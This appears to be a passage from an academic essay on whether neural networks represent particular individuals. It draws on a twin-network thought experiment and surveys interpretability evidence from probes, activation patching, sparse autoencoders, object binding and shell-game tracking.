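All the proposals so far look for something that connects a state to an object. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that this approach is too simple even for people. We can't inspect what another speaker has in mind on hearing "Paris", so we judge whether they mean the French capital by what they do with the word, such as telling the city apart from Paris, Texas, answering questions about it, and accepting correction. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities a *referential profile*. Profiles can differ between speakers, as long as they overlap enough for people to talk about the same thing.

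In a language model, according to Rhee, training spreads a profile over a very large number of weights. The model predicts the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, by giving every token v a score:

z_v = ⟨h, e_v⟩ + b_v

Here h is the activation the model computes from the preceding text, e_v is a list of numbers belonging to the token, and b_v is a constant. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, so the score is high when h and e_v point in a similar direction. The model then converts the scores into probabilities. During training, each example raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the scores of all the others, most strongly those the model had given a high probability. After "The Louvre is in", for instance, training raises the score of "Paris" and lowers that of "Berlin". Over many such examples, the model's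 weights change so that it favors different continuations in different contexts.

If this is right, the evidence that a model represents Paris would be that it keeps the city distinct from others and carries facts about it from one context to another. An experimenter should not expect to find one unit or one fixed pattern that stands for Paris.

Rhee's account concerns reference that a model inherits from human language, so it does not automatically extend to a face-matching network. Some parts of a profile do not need words, however. A network can match Ana's pictures across decades and distinguish her from women who resemble her, and further training can correct its errors. But it cannot answer questions about her or draw conclusions from what it is told, and Rhee does not say how much of a profile is enough for reference.

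A profile of abilities also cannot distinguish between two individuals if the abilities are exactly the same towards both. Rhee does not claim that it can. He accepts that a history of use connects an expression with its referent, and adds profiles to explain how a model uses that connection. For a wordless state, some other kind of history would have to make the connection.

### One network for each twin

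Suppose an engineer builds two networks with the same design and starting weights. One learns from photographs of Ana and the other from photographs of her twin, Bea. By coincidence, every photograph of Ana matches one of Bea pixel for pixel. Both networks also receive the same pictures of a thousand other people. The engineer labels the pictures of each twin "17" and shows each network its pictures in the same order.

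Write θ₀ for the starting weights, T for the training procedure, and D_A and D_B for the two sets of training data. If T involves no chance, the final weights are

θ_A = T(θ₀, D_A) and θ_B = T(θ₀, D_B)

As lists of numbers, D_A and D_B are the same, so θ_A and θ_B are the same too. The networks will compute identical activations for any picture and respond identically if an experimenter makes the same intervention on their activations.

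The engineer now shows both networks a new photograph of Bea, and both output "17". If a state's history fixes its referent, only the network trained on Ana has made a mistake. Someone would have to find out who sat for the training photographs to discover this, because examining the networks could not reveal it.

Cappelen and Dever accept this kind of result. They say that two people whose brains have the same internal organisation can have beliefs about different liquids if one lives among water and the other among something that merely resembles it. They compare looking for content inside a network to examining a coin's molecules to find out what makes it valuable. Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions also seem to favour Ana as the referent in the first network, because its training data contained information about her but not her sister.

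The frog's problem comes back here, though. Training would have gone exactly the same way if Bea had sat for the first set of photographs, so it is hard to see how the network could have benefited from a state that responded to Ana *in particular*, as opposed to anyone with her appearance. A defender can fairly reply that functions depend on what happened, not on what would have happened, and that Ana caused the pictures. But then her causal role mostly determines why the state is about her and not her sister. The appeal to function mainly explains why a response to someone else can count as an error.

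An *internalist* holds that content depends only on what is inside a system, and so must say that the two networks represent the same thing. The obvious candidate is a type, roughly "someone who looks like this". The internalist can accept that Ana caused the state in one network and Bea the state in the other. Evans said much the same about photographs. On this view, "17" is correct for either twin in both networks, and only the engineer, who knows whose pictures went in, connects it with one of them.

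The internalist can add that the supposed difference in content explains nothing about the networks' behavior, since they behave identically. Donald Davidson's Swampman case supports the same point. Davidson imagined a freak physical event that produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person. The copy has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so if content requires a history of selection, it has no thoughts, however sensibly it talks. On the same view, if a random number generator happened to produce the weights in θ_A, the network would represent nobody, yet it would sort photographs as well as the other two.

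A more moderate internalist could allow the networks to have different referents but say that they share the content that matters for explaining behaviour. Cappelen and Dever describe an imaginary safety program, Lockdown, which is the same in Oslo and Stockholm, but whose output "safe" means that it is safe to go out in the city where someone runs it. Similarly, the state behind "17" might mean something like "the person my pictures came from" in both networks, while the training history determines whether that person is Ana or Bea. This is a little like causal descriptivism, and it raises the same question of whether the network represents its own past at all or whether the history is enough without that.

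People who favour the historical view can point to errors. If a guard uses the first network to admit only Ana to a building and ends up admitting Bea, something has gone wrong. There is no mistake if a guard who is expecting Bea uses the second network and admits her. The internalist will say that the guards' purposes explain this difference. But the engineer's purpose in collecting Ana's photographs is also part of the network's history, so the two sides may disagree less about the facts than about whether to count them as part of the network's content.

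In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content for networks should explain how error is possible and help predict what happens when someone interferes with a network's states. The content that the twin networks share is enough to predict the effect of any interference, but it does not explain error, because it does not make one network right about Bea and the other wrong.

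Even those who appeal to history can disagree about how much of it counts. Suppose the engineer copies the first network onto Bea's phone, where it unlocks the screen for her every day for ten years without further training. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that attaching a language model to a robot gives the model no new referential connection unless its training continues, so on their account the state on the phone should still be about Ana. Cappelen and Dever allow a file's dominant source to change because its users' interests have changed, even if the information in it stays the same, so they could say the state is now about Bea.

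## How can one test what an internal state stands for?

The engineer with the two identical networks can record every activation they compute, but each is only a list of numbers. To find out what the numbers stand for, researchers either try to read information out of them, or change them and see what happens to the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys the main methods.

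### Training a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that an experimenter trains on a network's activations while leaving the network itself unchanged. Suppose the experimenter wants to know whether a face-matching network's activations contain information about glasses. She shows the network a few thousand photographs, records the activation h at one layer for each, and labels each photograph by whether the person is wearing glasses. The simplest probe then computes

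score = w · h + b

where w holds one weight for each number in the activation and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until photographs with glasses get high scores and the others get low ones. If the probe also works on new photographs, the activations contain information about glasses that a weighted sum can extract. If it fails, the information may be absent, or it may be there in a form that this probe is too simple to extract.

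Even a very accurate probe does not show that the network uses the information. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. For example, a face-matching network might retain the colour of the wall behind a person even though that colour does not affect its output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar finding in people. Researchers can tell what category of thing a person is seeing from activity in many parts of the visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how the person will categorise it.

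### When the probe learns the answer itself

A flexible probe with enough training data may learn to do the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then built a *control task* by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeping it wherever the word appeared, so that "dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. The random labels follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang defined

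selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

A linear probe, which uses only weighted sums, reached 97.2% accuracy on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe's accuracy on the real labels is weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn almost any labelling. Cutting the extra layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real labels by only a tenth of a point.

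The method assumes that the activations contribute nothing to success on the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Random labels are easier to learn from activations that make it easy to tell which word is present, whereas a probe that succeeded without help from the activations would learn them equally well from any activations. Hewitt and Liang saw signs of this in ELMo. Accuracy was slightly higher at the first layer than at the second, but selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because each word is easier to identify from the first layer.

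A probe's ability to learn random labels is a weakness in a study of grammar but could be useful in a study of individuals. For example, suppose a probe sorts new photographs of familiar people into politicians and others with 90% accuracy. The experimenter then randomly assigns each person one of the two labels, and a newly trained probe still gets 85% right. The selectivity, which is the difference between the two accuracies, is only 5 points, so the first probe is poor evidence that the activations encode occupation. But the second probe could label new photographs this accurately only if the activations enabled it to tell the people apart.

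A control can also target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying one of a language model's intermediate states into another run would make that run succeed. States from early in the model's reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state came. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. The real probes outperformed the controls at all 50 combinations of task and layer in the main analysis, so they must have picked up more than position. If all of Ana's pictures came from one studio, an experimenter could similarly shuffle the names among pictures from that studio.

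### Ranking candidates

Similarity ranking needs no trained probe. The experimenter chooses one photograph of Ana as the query and eleven others as candidates, only one of which shows Ana. The experimenter then ranks the candidates by how close their activations are to the query's, closest first. If the candidate showing Ana is in position r, the trial scores 1/r, its *reciprocal rank*. The average over many trials is the *mean reciprocal rank*. *A Study of Prior Case Retrieval* (2026) uses it to measure how early a search of Indian court records returns a relevant case.

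If the order were random, Ana's photograph would be equally likely to land in each of the eleven positions, and the expected score would be

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11) / 11 ≈ 3.02 / 11 ≈ 0.27

So a network that encoded nothing about faces would average about 0.27 rather than zero.

Now suppose the mean is 0.9. Each trial scores 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so this mean must come from a mix of ranks. Ana might come first in 80% of trials and second in the rest, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9. If she came last in the rest, she would need to come first in 89%. A mean of 0.9 therefore means that she came first in 80% to 89% of trials, compared with 9% by chance.

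How impressive this is depends on the other ten candidates. If they all show cars, a state that stands only for "woman" would score 1. If four of them show women with Ana's hair and build, and the network encodes only hair and build, five candidates tie for first place and the expected score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/5, or about 0.46. If one of them shows her twin Bea, and the network distinguishes both twins from everyone else but not from each other, the expected score is 0.75. A mean of 0.9 over many trials that all include Bea would be good evidence that the activations reflect some difference between the twins' photographs, although the cameras might have caused that difference.

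### Reading a middle layer as words

The *logit lens* takes the last step of a language model, which scores every token, and applies it to an activation from an earlier layer:

scores = W h

Here h is the earlier activation, and W is the table of numbers the model normally uses at the end, with one row for each token. The result is a list of the tokens the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model reads the sequence A B C A B. The token C may enter the top twenty at layer 6 and then climb to first place at the final layer.

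Earlier layers may encode information in a different format from the final one, which can make the list misleading. The *tuned lens* corrects for this with a small translation step that researchers train for each layer. The *Jacobian lens*, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, instead estimates how small changes to the earlier activation tend to affect later output. It works best in a band of intermediate layers.

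All three lenses produce tokens, which is a serious limitation here. If "photo" appears at the top of the list, it might be the start of "photoperiodism" or another word. A referent with no name in the vocabulary cannot appear by name, though words associated with it might. A lens can therefore provide evidence that a model has a name available before it outputs one, but failing to find a name is no evidence that the model lacks a state about the thing. Lenses cannot be used on a face-matching network that has no vocabulary.

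### Changing the activation

*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of a network into another. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, applied it to the small language model GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Let Δ be the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The experimenter runs the model on this sentence, and then on one that differs only in using two other names, which gives neither Mary nor John much of an advantage. She runs the second sentence again, but at one place in the network replaces the activation with the one from the first run. The effect is

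recovery = (Δ after patching − Δ for the second sentence) / (Δ for the first sentence − Δ for the second sentence)

If Δ is 4 for the first sentence, 0 for the second, and 3 after patching, recovery is 0.75. Munigety found a recovery of 1.02 from patching a single *attention head*, a component that moves information from one word's position to another's. The head's output alone restored the whole preference, so it must carry information about which name comes next. But "Mary" in the sentence doesn't refer to any particular person, so the result shows at most that the head carries information about a name, not about a person.

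*Ablation* removes information instead. To erase what a linear probe found, an experimenter can subtract the part of the activation that lies along the probe's weights:

h′ = h − (h · w / |w|²) w

If a network's output gets worse after a researcher erases information from its internal state, the network was probably using that information. Harding argues in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that the output should also get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after a singular subject. Erasing information about number should make the two about equally likely. If the model switches to "was" instead, the edit has probably damaged something else.

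A lack of change is harder to interpret, because the network may have the same information elsewhere. Munigety identified fifteen internal features that each responded selectively to one name. Ablating a single feature lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.7, but the model was still accurate on 98% of prompts when all fifteen were ablated at once. Hu and colleagues compare this sort of recovery to results from zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the region. The later parts of a network can similarly compensate for a missing component. Patching results can also vary with the choice of second input and the measure of success.

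### What a test for one object needs

Harding proposes three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. Harding's examples are mostly general properties, such as being a noun. A test of whether a state stands for one particular object must also rule out that it stands for a kind of thing, or for one way the object looks.

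In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a direction in the activations of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge. Activity along this direction rose for mentions of the bridge in several languages, for descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", and for pictures of it (discussed in Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*).

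This stability across views and descriptions matters because a singular thought does not pick out its object merely as whatever has certain properties. If a state responded only to the words "orange bridge", the simplest explanation would be that it stood for that description. Both the state's activity and its effects should be stable. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the name features still responded, but ablating them changed the output much less.

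One can test whether a state is specific to one thing by checking whether it responds less to close lookalikes. Templeton and colleagues found that activity was strongest for the Golden Gate Bridge and weaker for similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. This counts against the idea that the state stands for bridges or famous landmarks in general. A harder test would use the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon, a suspension bridge of similar colour and design. On Evans's view, a thinker who cannot distinguish an object from all others does not know which object the thought is about. Recanati, however, holds that a mental file on Ana can be about her even if its owner would also accept Bea as Ana, so failing this test would not show that the state is about a type of face.

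The network must also use the state, because a representation, as Williams and colleagues use the term, has the function of guiding behaviour. When Templeton and colleagues forced the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature clearly affects the output, but the setting was extreme, and a feature that stood only for the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" might have had the same effect. A more informative test would replace the activation for the Golden Gate Bridge with the one for the Brooklyn Bridge in a sentence that names neither, and check whether the model's answers about the city, the colour and the water below all change together. Harding adds that an edit should leave information about other properties roughly unchanged, which an experimenter can check by training probes for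 those properties.

The last requirement is that the state can be wrong, meaning it can be about Ana even when the photograph shows Bea. Information alone does not make this possible, as the case of the twins showed. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that, on the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict account, a state can carry the information that Ana is present only if she is.

Harding tests for error by finding an input that the system gets wrong, moving the activation towards the true label, and checking whether the output improves. Suppose the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If moving the activation towards "noun" makes BERT classify the sentence as grammatical, that supports the explanation that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. For the network trained on Ana, the experimenter could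 take a photograph of Bea that produces "17", move the activation towards the pattern for Bea, and see whether the output changes.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects Harding's requirement that a representation must be able to misrepresent. It argues that even a mostly inaccurate representation can support reliable success, so misrepresentation alone does not explain failure. This is a reasonable objection to using the requirement as a general mark of representation, but it has less force here, because responding to Bea is a mistake if the state stands for Ana but not if it stands for a type of face.

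A more serious difficulty for this purpose is that the experimenter has to supply the true label the test needs. Harding accepts this and makes representation relative to a task that the experimenter specifies. The test can show that an activation led to an error by the standard of that task, but not that the standard is right.

### One activation, several decompositions

Templeton and colleagues found the bridge feature with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a large dictionary:

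h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

The d's are the directions, or features, and most of the z's are zero for any one input. Many dictionaries can fit the same activations, so a dictionary can't simply be read as a list of what the network represents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained large sparse autoencoders on the same part of the language model Llama 3 8B, starting from different random numbers, and found that only 30% of the features matched.

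In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 smaller dictionaries on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. The features that almost never reappeared still occupied, as a group, much the same region of activation space in each dictionary. So if an experimenter finds no feature for Ana in one dictionary, the network may still represent her by a combination of features.

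Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use a second autoencoder to split a feature for Einstein into parts that include "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A descriptivist might see this as support for the cluster theory, but Max Planck also fits all three descriptions, so if the original feature distinguishes Einstein from Planck, it must contain something more than these three. The split also depends on the method. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes, which one dictionary might record as six features and a larger one as nine combinations such as "blue square". Williams and colleagues doubt that any decomposition is uniquely correct, and recommend judging each by what it helps researchers explain, predict or change. On that view, neither finding a single feature for Einstein nor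 splitting it shows whether the network needs descriptions to represent him.

### When the tests disagree

An experimenter who relied only on selective responses could pick the wrong features. The more exclusively one of Munigety's name features responded to a single name, the less it tended to affect the output (a correlation of −0.56). Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report a similar mismatch, in which a probe is accurate but pushing the activation in the probe's direction does not reliably change behaviour. They explain that both results can be right because a probe measures an association, while a push measures the effect of an intervention. If the activations for Ana pass the first test and fail the second, the experimenter can say that they contain information about her, but not that the network uses it.

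Joshi and colleagues also compare interpretation to examining two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, so an observer needs a magnet to tell them apart. Similarly, two hypotheses about an activation may both fit every test so far, but a new kind of test may separate them.

No such test could distinguish the network trained on Ana from the one trained on Bea, because the two networks do not differ internally the way the filings do. Harding allows that it may be indeterminate which of two properties a state represents when they are too closely correlated to control for separately. Someone who thinks history fixes reference would deny that the referent is indeterminate here.

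## Can a network tell apart two objects that look the same?

The networks trained on Ana and Bea each received pictures of only one twin. But a single network can receive a photograph of two identical objects, such as white cups from the same set. A description of one cup's shape, colour and material fits the other equally well, so a network that distinguishes the cups must use something besides their appearance.

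A network could still use a description to tell two identical cups apart, because "the cup on the left" fits only one of them. In a still photograph, only position distinguishes the cups. If someone swaps their positions exactly and takes a second photograph, the two images are identical pixel for pixel, so the network computes the same activations whichever cup is on the left. A video of the swap is a harder test. Its first and last frames look the same, but the frames in between show that the cups have changed places.

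### Which patches go together

A *vision transformer* cuts an image into a grid of small square patches and computes an activation for each patch at every layer. A cup usually covers several patches, so the network needs some way to represent that those patches belong together, which researchers call *binding*.

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for binding in several vision transformers, chiefly DINOv2, which learned from images alone and so never received a name for anything. They trained a probe to judge whether two patches lay on the same object:

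P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b)

Here x and y are the activations for the two patches, W is a table of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The probe is *quadratic*, meaning it multiplies numbers from one activation by numbers from the other. A linear probe, which gives each patch a score and adds the two scores, fails even in an easy case. Suppose patches on one cup have the number 1 and patches on the other have −1. The sum is 2 or −2 for two patches on the same cup and 0 for patches on different cups, so no single cut-off separates the two kinds of pair. Multiplying the numbers gives 1 for the same cup and −1 for different cups, which a single cut-off can separate.

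The quadratic probe correctly classified 90.2% of patch pairs as same-object or different-object at the best layer of DINOv2-Large. Always answering "different" would have scored 72.6%, because most pairs of patches lie on different objects. A rule based only on the distance between the two activations scored 77.2%. A probe that sorted each patch into a class, such as "car", and then compared the classes also did worse than the quadratic probe, so the activations seem to carry information beyond the kind of object.

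Other networks of similar design scored lower. One trained to classify photographs scored 84.2%, CLIP scored 82.9%, and a *masked autoencoder*, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, scored 76.3%. Li and colleagues concluded that networks acquire binding through certain kinds of training rather than from their design.

That conclusion may depend on the images used. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained the same kind of probe on images of two identical blobs a few pixels apart. The masked autoencoder now reached 99.0%, the highest score of the seven networks they tested. Rotating or shuffling the patches within each blob, which broke up its outline, lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 points, to between 81% and 87%, compared with about 50% for guessing. An unbroken outline therefore helps, but most of the success must come from other cues, such as how close together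 the patches are.

### A feature part and a binding part

Li and colleagues suppose that a patch's activation is a sum of two parts:

h = f + b

The feature part f holds what the patch looks like, and the binding part b holds which other patches it belongs with. Matching patches on two identical cars should have nearly the same f, so subtracting one activation from the other leaves roughly the difference between their binding parts. When the researchers did this with four identical red cars, the differences from the first car formed a separate cluster for each of the other three.

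These differences must come from the patches' positions. A transformer adds a position code to each patch before the first layer. Li and colleagues prove that without these codes, two identical patches would have identical activations after an attention layer. The layer would compare both with the same set of patches in the same way, regardless of their neighbors in the image.

Another test picture contained two identical red cars, a red car of a different make, and a red boat. The probe separated the cars in the middle layers but increasingly treated all of them as one object in the later layers, where information about position also faded.

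Li and colleagues shuffled the binding part among the patches of each image to test whether the network uses it. They then trained a new classifier to outline individual objects from the altered activations. The average overlap between its outlines and the true ones fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. Giving every patch the average binding part of its true object instead raised the overlap to 37.0%, but this gave the classifier some information about the true outlines. Shuffling also made the network worse at its original training task. This is some evidence that the binding part matters, but shuffling almost any part of an activation might impair performance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link between binding and success on other tasks.

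### How far the signal reaches

If the activations recorded which object each patch belonged to, a probe should link the two ends of a bus as easily as two neighbouring patches on its door. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that it does not. For two patches of the same object at distance d, the probability that the probe links them is roughly

P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

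Only the first term, not c, shrinks with distance. For DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than fifteen patches apart. The fitted λ was 5.5 patches, so the first term loses almost two-thirds of its size every 5.5 patches. In another set of photographs, the probe correctly linked 97.5% of pairs on objects covering two to four patches, but only 61.6% on the largest objects.

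The part of the signal that does not fade seems to reflect the kind of object. The probe was 12 to 13 points less likely to separate two objects of the same class, such as two cars, than two objects of different classes. The gap remained when Singal compared only pairs at matching distances. It was only about half as large when Singal measured how similar the activations were, without a trained probe.

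This makes the 90.2% much weaker evidence that the network represents individual objects. Two patches on one object are usually close together, so a probe can score well by linking neighbouring patches. Much of the score could come from a signal that nearby patches go together, plus some grouping by class. That might be enough to separate two cups standing well apart, but it would not give the network a single state for each cup. Singal's results do not rule out such a state, since the probe may miss information in another form.

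### Two zebras and their addresses

*Objects as Addresses* (2026) controls for the distance between patches. It compares pairs of patches on one zebra with pairs on two different zebras, and matches them so that each offset, such as three patches horizontally and one vertically, is equally common in both groups. The score is the chance that a same-zebra pair ranks above a different-zebra pair, so guessing gives 0.5. When both patches are on the same kind of object, ranking pairs by closeness alone scores 0.79 before matching and 0.5 after.

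With matched pairs, plain similarity between patch activations scored only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight networks, while comparisons inside the best attention heads scored 0.62 to 0.81. In an attention head, each patch has a *query*, which the head compares with a *key* for every patch in the image. The better a key matches the query, the more information the patch takes in from that key's location. The patch's *attention address* is the average of these locations, weighted by how much the patch takes in from each.

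Patches on one individual, such as a person's head and torso, tend to share an address even if they look nothing alike. The researchers also pasted pixel-identical copies of a zebra onto one background. Each copy got its own address, and when they moved one copy, its address moved with it while the other's barely changed. This was at layer 10 of 12, although the earlier probe could no longer distinguish identical cars near the top of the network. The head therefore distinguishes identical objects, and editing the part of a query that encodes where to look redirects the query from one individual to another.

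An attention address is a location in the image, though. It follows the zebra from one image to the next because the network recomputes it for each one. If the two copies swapped places exactly, the image would be the same, so both addresses would stay where they were.

### Binding codes in language models

Language models have a similar problem with sentences. If a text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, a model has to keep track of which country goes with which person. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that the model adds one code to the activations for "Alice" and "France", and another to those for "Bob" and "Thailand". When asked about Bob, the model selects the country whose code matches his.

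The researchers tested this on the 30-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA. They estimated the difference between the two codes and used it to swap them. Swapping only the people's codes cut the accuracy of the answers about the first person from 99% to 0%, because the model now gave the other person's city. Swapping only the countries' codes had the same effect. Swapping both brought accuracy back to 97%. Changes of the same size in random directions had almost no effect.

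The codes carried over from one topic to another. On a task with three people, where chance is 33%, the model scored 88% when the researchers replaced its codes with ones estimated from the same task. It scored 71% with codes estimated from sentences about coloured shapes.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) later found that language models combine a code for order with two other mechanisms. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) illustrates one of them with a question about which box holds the jam. The model can use the jam's place in the order of things mentioned, or it can look for the word "jam", which works only if there is just one jar of jam.

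### Two cups in numbers

Suppose a picture shows two identical white cups, with a coin in front of the first and a key in front of the second. A simplified model gives each thing two feature numbers and two binding numbers:

| Thing | Feature numbers | Binding numbers |
|---|---|---|
| First cup | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Second cup | 3, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Coin | 0, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Key | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

To answer "What is in front of the white cup?", the model can compare the features of a white cup with those of each cup. Both comparisons give 3×3 + 1×1 = 10, so the model cannot use features to tell which cup the question is about.

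Now a finger points at the first cup. The model compares the binding numbers there, (1, 0), with those of the coin and the key. The coin scores 1×1 + 0×0 = 1 and the key scores 1×0 + 0×1 = 0, so the answer is "coin".

If an experimenter swaps the binding numbers of the two cups, the finger leads to (0, 1). The coin now scores 0 and the key scores 1, so the answer changes to "key", although no feature number has changed. If the experimenter also swaps the binding numbers of the coin and the key, the answer goes back to "coin". Feng and Steinhardt found this pattern with people and countries.

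After both swaps, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have traded places everywhere, and no answer has changed. The binding numbers record only which things go together, much like the private label on a mental file. They don't describe the cup, and they can't pick it out by themselves, since the model might assign (1, 0) to a teapot in the next picture. If (1, 0) stands for the first cup here, it is because this cup led the model to assign it.

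### Indices for places in a picture

*Vision-language models* take in images and text together. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) studied how one of them, Qwen2-VL, describes a scene with several coloured shapes. Partway through the network, the activation at the end of the prompt reflected the location of the object the model would describe next. A few layers later, it reflected that object's colour and shape. The model seemed to locate the object first and then use the location to retrieve its features.

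The researchers tested this by asking a model for the colour of one of four shapes. They calculated the average difference between the keys at two positions and used it to swap the positions of two objects inside the model. When they did this in the layers that look up features, the model gave the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the pair of positions.

The indices were less distinct when objects had features in common. With nine objects, accuracy was 99% if they all differed in colour and shape, and 89% if they shared a few colours and shapes. With sixteen objects, the figures were 79% and 59%. Copying in the clearer position signal from the easier pictures recovered about half of the lost accuracy. No two objects in these pictures were identical, so a description such as "the red square" always fitted just one. But the index became less reliable as descriptions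 became more alike, which is when it would be most useful for telling objects apart.

Assouel and colleagues compare these indices to the visual indexes that Pylyshyn proposed in people. Both help to retrieve an object's features without encoding them. But a follow-up by Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, suggests that the comparison holds only partly. In five models, they found that the position signal comes mainly from the part of the network that processes the image, and that it spreads into the background. In pictures of three coloured squares, swapping the activations for two squares reliably changed the answer only when the swap included the strips of background around them.

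When the researchers removed this signal, the language part of the model rebuilt some of it on the squares themselves. The main signal also affects answers about ordinary photographs. Strengthening it corrected 40% of one model's errors about where things were and 54% of another's, while random changes corrected 10% and 13%.

A visual index is supposed to stick to one object. A signal that covers a whole strip of the picture is more like a code for "left", "middle" or "right", and "the square on the left" is a description. The backup signal on the squares is closer to Pylyshyn's idea of an index. But his indexes also stay with an object as it moves, which no experiment with still pictures can test.

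### When the cups move

In the shell game, someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups and shuffles them. For *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) made videos in which three identical cups or cards change places five times. No single frame shows which one is the target. They tested vision-language models current in early 2026, and all scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, including Gemini 3 Pro at 34%.

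Gemini 3 Pro scored much higher, 80%, on an older set of real videos, but some of those clips had transparent cups or cups that looked different, and others had no shuffling. When the cups look different, a model can find the right one in the last frame without following it. When Liu and Lee kept only clips in which someone shuffled three identical, opaque cups, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%.

The models' design is part of the problem. The effect of each swap depends on all the earlier ones, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to work through them. Liu and Lee proved that, given a widely held conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer that answers straight away cannot follow five or more identical objects through arbitrarily long videos. Writing out intermediate steps avoids this limit. A model they trained to write down the target's path before answering scored above 90%.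 In November 2026, *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* showed that a model can also track the hidden object internally, without writing anything or using outside tools, by carrying a state forward from one group of frames to the next.

These models may only be updating a location. In Liu and Lee's videos, a cup always moves less than half the smallest gap between cups between frames, so picking the cup nearest to the last known position would always work. The same could be said of people tracking identical crosses. But two videos can end on exactly the same frame and have different right answers because the ball went under a different cup at the start. To answer both correctly, a model must have a state that depends on the cup's history, which a still picture doesn't require. Like an object file, that state can be wrong about whether this is the same cup.

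### Adding it all up at the end

A language model can face the same task in words. In one test, a text lists what is in each of seven boxes and then describes changes, such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". It could keep a running record of every box, or it could gather the relevant information only when it reaches that sentence.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found evidence for the second strategy. They trained probes on the activation at the last word before the answer. Probes for which box each object was in were right for less than 30% of the objects mentioned in the text, where chance was about 12%. Probes for whether an object was in the box the question asked about were right nearly 90% of the time, where chance was about 50%. The model seemed to gather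 the relevant facts in parallel once it had the question, and it did not work through the changes in order from layer to layer. The researchers also found no running record in the activations for the individual instructions, though one might exist in a form that these linear probes could not read.

Whether this counts as tracking an object depends on what tracking requires. A mental file might need only entries that the thinker can combine when a question comes up, just as someone who keeps receipts in a drawer can add them up when asked how much they have spent. But the visual system updates its object files as it goes, and on this evidence the models have nothing like that for each item.

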